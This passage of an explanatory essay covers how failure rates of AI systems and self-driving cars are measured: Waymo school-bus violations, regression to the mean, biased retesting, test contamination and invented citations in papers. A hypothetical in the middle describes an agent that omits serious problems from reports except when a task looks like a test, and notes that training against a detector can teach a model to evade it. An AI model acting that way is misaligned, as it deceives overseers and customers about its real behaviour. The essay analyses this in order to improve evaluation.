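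A low overall crash rate can also hide a specific failure. In 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, sometimes after slowing down or stopping first. Waymo told the regulator that it had updated the software in all affected cars by November, and it recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December.

The violations continued, and the school district in Austin had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, the latest two days before its statement, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The inquiry has not yet concluded.

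One incident shows how hard it can be to tell what needs repairing. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Waymo car that came upon a school bus in Austin on 12 January. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a question to a remote human assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus. A test of the driving software alone might have counted the car's stop as a success, but the whole system, including the remote assistant, failed.

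Nobody crashed, so the incident does not appear in the crash statistics. The school district knew about these violations because its buses carry cameras.

Waymo says it has improved how its cars behave around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the rule of three requires a count of trials, not months. Schools close for the summer, and a car receives a citation only if someone records the violation and acts on it. If Waymo could show that its cars had encountered 3,000 stopped school buses on camera and passed none of them, the rule would put the failure rate below about 0.1%.

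### Failures that disappear without a repair

Some failures seem to go away because of how people found them. Suppose an assistant fails each of 1,000 prompts 10% of the time. Its developer tries every prompt once, collects the 100 or so that fail, and runs only those again a month later. About 90 of them pass. The developer could truthfully report that 90% of known failures did not recur, although nobody has changed the model.

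When prompts that failed a test are run again, fewer of them tend to fail, even if the model hasn't changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it affects only random failures. If 20 of 1,000 prompts always fail and the others fail 5% of the time, the first run will produce about 69 failures, and rerunning those 69 prompts will produce about 22. Failures appear to fall by two thirds, and nearly all of those that remain are systematic.

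Famous failures are especially prone to this effect. People share a screenshot because the answer was absurd, and usually nobody records how many sensible answers came before it. If the failure happened once in 50 attempts, 98% of the people who tried the same prompt once would not see it, even if nothing had been fixed. This could also explain the apparent patch that Marcus saw in ChatGPT's answers about Venezuela.

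The same problem can affect a benchmark that consists of past failures. In Humanity's First Exam, a seed prompt qualified if it produced at least one wrong answer in 20 attempts, so a prompt that every model got right 99% of the time still had an 18% chance of qualifying. Published research has a milder version of the problem, because striking results are more likely to be published and some of them are striking partly by luck. This may explain some of the shrinkage in the 50 findings that Queen and Zou retested, but it can hardly explain a fall in invented citations from 55% to almost none.

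Running the old model again alongside the new one removes the effect of luck, but the comparison is still biased if the test cases were chosen because the old model failed on them. Suppose the old model always fails on 50 of 1,000 prompts and the new model always fails on a different 50. They are equally reliable, but on the old model's 50 failures, the new model gets everything right and the old one gets everything wrong. OpenAI's comparisons on conversations where users had flagged errors may have this problem, so GPT-6 Sol's halved error rate there may overstate the improvement in ordinary use. A fair comparison needs cases chosen without regard to how either model answered them.

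Developers can also get a clean result by repeating the test until the model passes. A model with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without a mistake. If its developer makes a trivial change after each failed run and tries again, the chance of at least one clean run in ten is about 40%. Anyone who sees only the final run and applies the rule of three will wrongly conclude that the failure rate is below 1%.

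### Tests that stop measuring the failure

A test also loses its value if the model has seen the answers. A model that fails on 10% of new questions but has memorised the answers to 80% of a test will fail on only 2% of that test. If a developer suspects a leak, only the fresh items should count as trials. For Humanity's First Exam, counting only the 432 private prompts would raise the bound after a perfect score from 0.55% to 0.69%. If only 30 items were fresh, the bound would be about 10%.

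Test recognition is harder to deal with, because it can happen even when the questions are completely new. A test often looks different from real work. The company may have an invented name, the files may be unusually tidy, or the task may offer an obvious chance to misbehave. A model can learn to respond to these signs even if nobody intended it to.

Suppose an agent omits serious problems from 10% of its reports. Its developer trains it on tasks that look like tests, and afterwards it mentions every problem whenever a task looks like a test. Ninety-five per cent of the developer's test tasks look like tests, but none of the customers' tasks do.

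| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with an omission in tests | 10% | 0.5% |
| Reports with an omission in use | 10% | 10% |

More trials would measure the 0.5% more precisely without revealing the 10%. A real case would probably be less extreme, since some of what the agent learned in tests should carry over to its work.

To find out whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, testers can build cases from real jobs, with the customers' permission, and check whether the failure rate rises as the cases become more realistic. If the model writes out its reasoning, they can also compare the cases where it mentions a test with those where it doesn't. A large difference would be a clear warning, but the absence of one would prove little, because a model can respond to the signs of a test without mentioning them. Training a model against a detector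 can also weaken the detector, since the model may learn to avoid whatever the detector picks up while keeping the behaviour.

The most direct check is to measure the failure in actual use and compare that with the test results. This is difficult for most failures because someone has to know the right answer.

### Invented citations in real papers

Invented references are an exception, because a cited work either exists or doesn't. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. They estimate that papers in the four collections contained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

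Zhao and colleagues estimated how many references were invented without judging each one individually. They looked up every title in large databases of academic work, cleaned up the references that failed to match, and searched for the remainder on Google Scholar. Some real references still fail such a search because of a typing error or an obscure source. The share without a match was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply, so they used the earlier level as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented.

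By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law. The data ended that month, so the total for the year assumes that the trends continued. The researchers consider that total a lower bound because they counted only titles that don't exist. A real paper cited for a claim it doesn't contain would pass their check.

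The method depends on the baseline staying the same. If authors had started to cite more works that databases don't cover, the extra unmatched references would look invented. But language models are the most likely main cause, because the excess was larger in papers whose wording suggested heavy use of AI and in fields with more such papers. Most of the increase came from papers in which at most a tenth of the references had no match, so a few careless authors do not explain it.

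A smaller investigation by Nature's journalists, described in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), also found a substantial problem. A company's software ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references looked. The journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and found that 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist. If the same rate, 65 in roughly 4,000, held for all of the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference. The true figure is probably higher, since the journalists did not check the less suspicious papers. But 22 of the 100 had genuine references, so relying on the software alone would have meant accusing some authors unfairly.

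The low rate of invented citations that Queen and Zou found in the newest models is compatible with the audit, which ended before those models came out. Older models remain in use, and a paper that appears this year may contain references its author collected from one of them last year. Wider use can also offset the improvement. Naddaf and Quill cite an experiment in which GPT-4o invented nearly 20% of 176 references. If a new model cut that rate to 2%, but people took ten times as many references from models without checking them, published papers would contain just as many invented references.

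These references often get past existing checks. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references in papers submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, although checking references is not the moderators' job. Among bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published version. However, Naddaf and Quill report that the screening software flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers catch many of them.

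Both results can be true because Zhao and colleagues could follow only preprints that a journal accepted, so their sample excludes any paper that an editor rejected for fake references. One journal editor told Nature that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January for this reason. Journals may therefore stop many of the worst papers but rarely correct the references in those they accept.

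### What would settle a claim of removal

If a developer claims that its research assistant no longer invents references, the developer has to state a rate before anyone can test the claim, for example fewer than one answer in 1,000 with an invented reference. The developer also has to specify which subjects the claim covers and whether the assistant can search the web. Counting answers instead of references makes sense because an assistant that invents one reference may well invent more in the same answer.

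Outsiders would write new questions after the developer had finished the model. By the rule of three, 3,000 answers without a failure would support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the model fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 such questions. But a model that only just met that target would have about a 5% chance of passing.

| True rate of answers with an invented reference | Chance of 3,000 clean answers |
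|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% |

A longer test that allowed a few failures would be less likely to reject a good model. If the testers ran 6,300 questions and allowed up to two failures, a pass would support the same claim, and a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass 97% of the time instead of 74%. The testers would have to set the number of questions and the number of failures allowed in advance, and publish every run.

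Testers should use the same version and software that customers use. In the school bus case, it took a school district with its own cameras to show that Waymo's updated cars were still passing buses.

Even a well-designed test covers only the questions its testers thought of, so someone also has to monitor the assistant in use. A developer could draw a random sample of real answers every week and look up each reference automatically. It would need to know how often its software fails to find genuine works and subtract that rate, as Zhao and colleagues did. A large service could check 300,000 answers this way at modest cost, enough to detect a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers.

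Checking takes much longer when someone must determine whether the assistant's sources support what it says. The postgraduates who checked claims for Halluhard needed about five minutes for each, so 3,000 claims would take 250 hours and 300,000 would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. An automatic judge would be much cheaper, but its own errors would hide any failure that occurs less often than those errors. For many important failures, then, it is feasible to show that the rate is below one in a thousand but not below one in 100,000.
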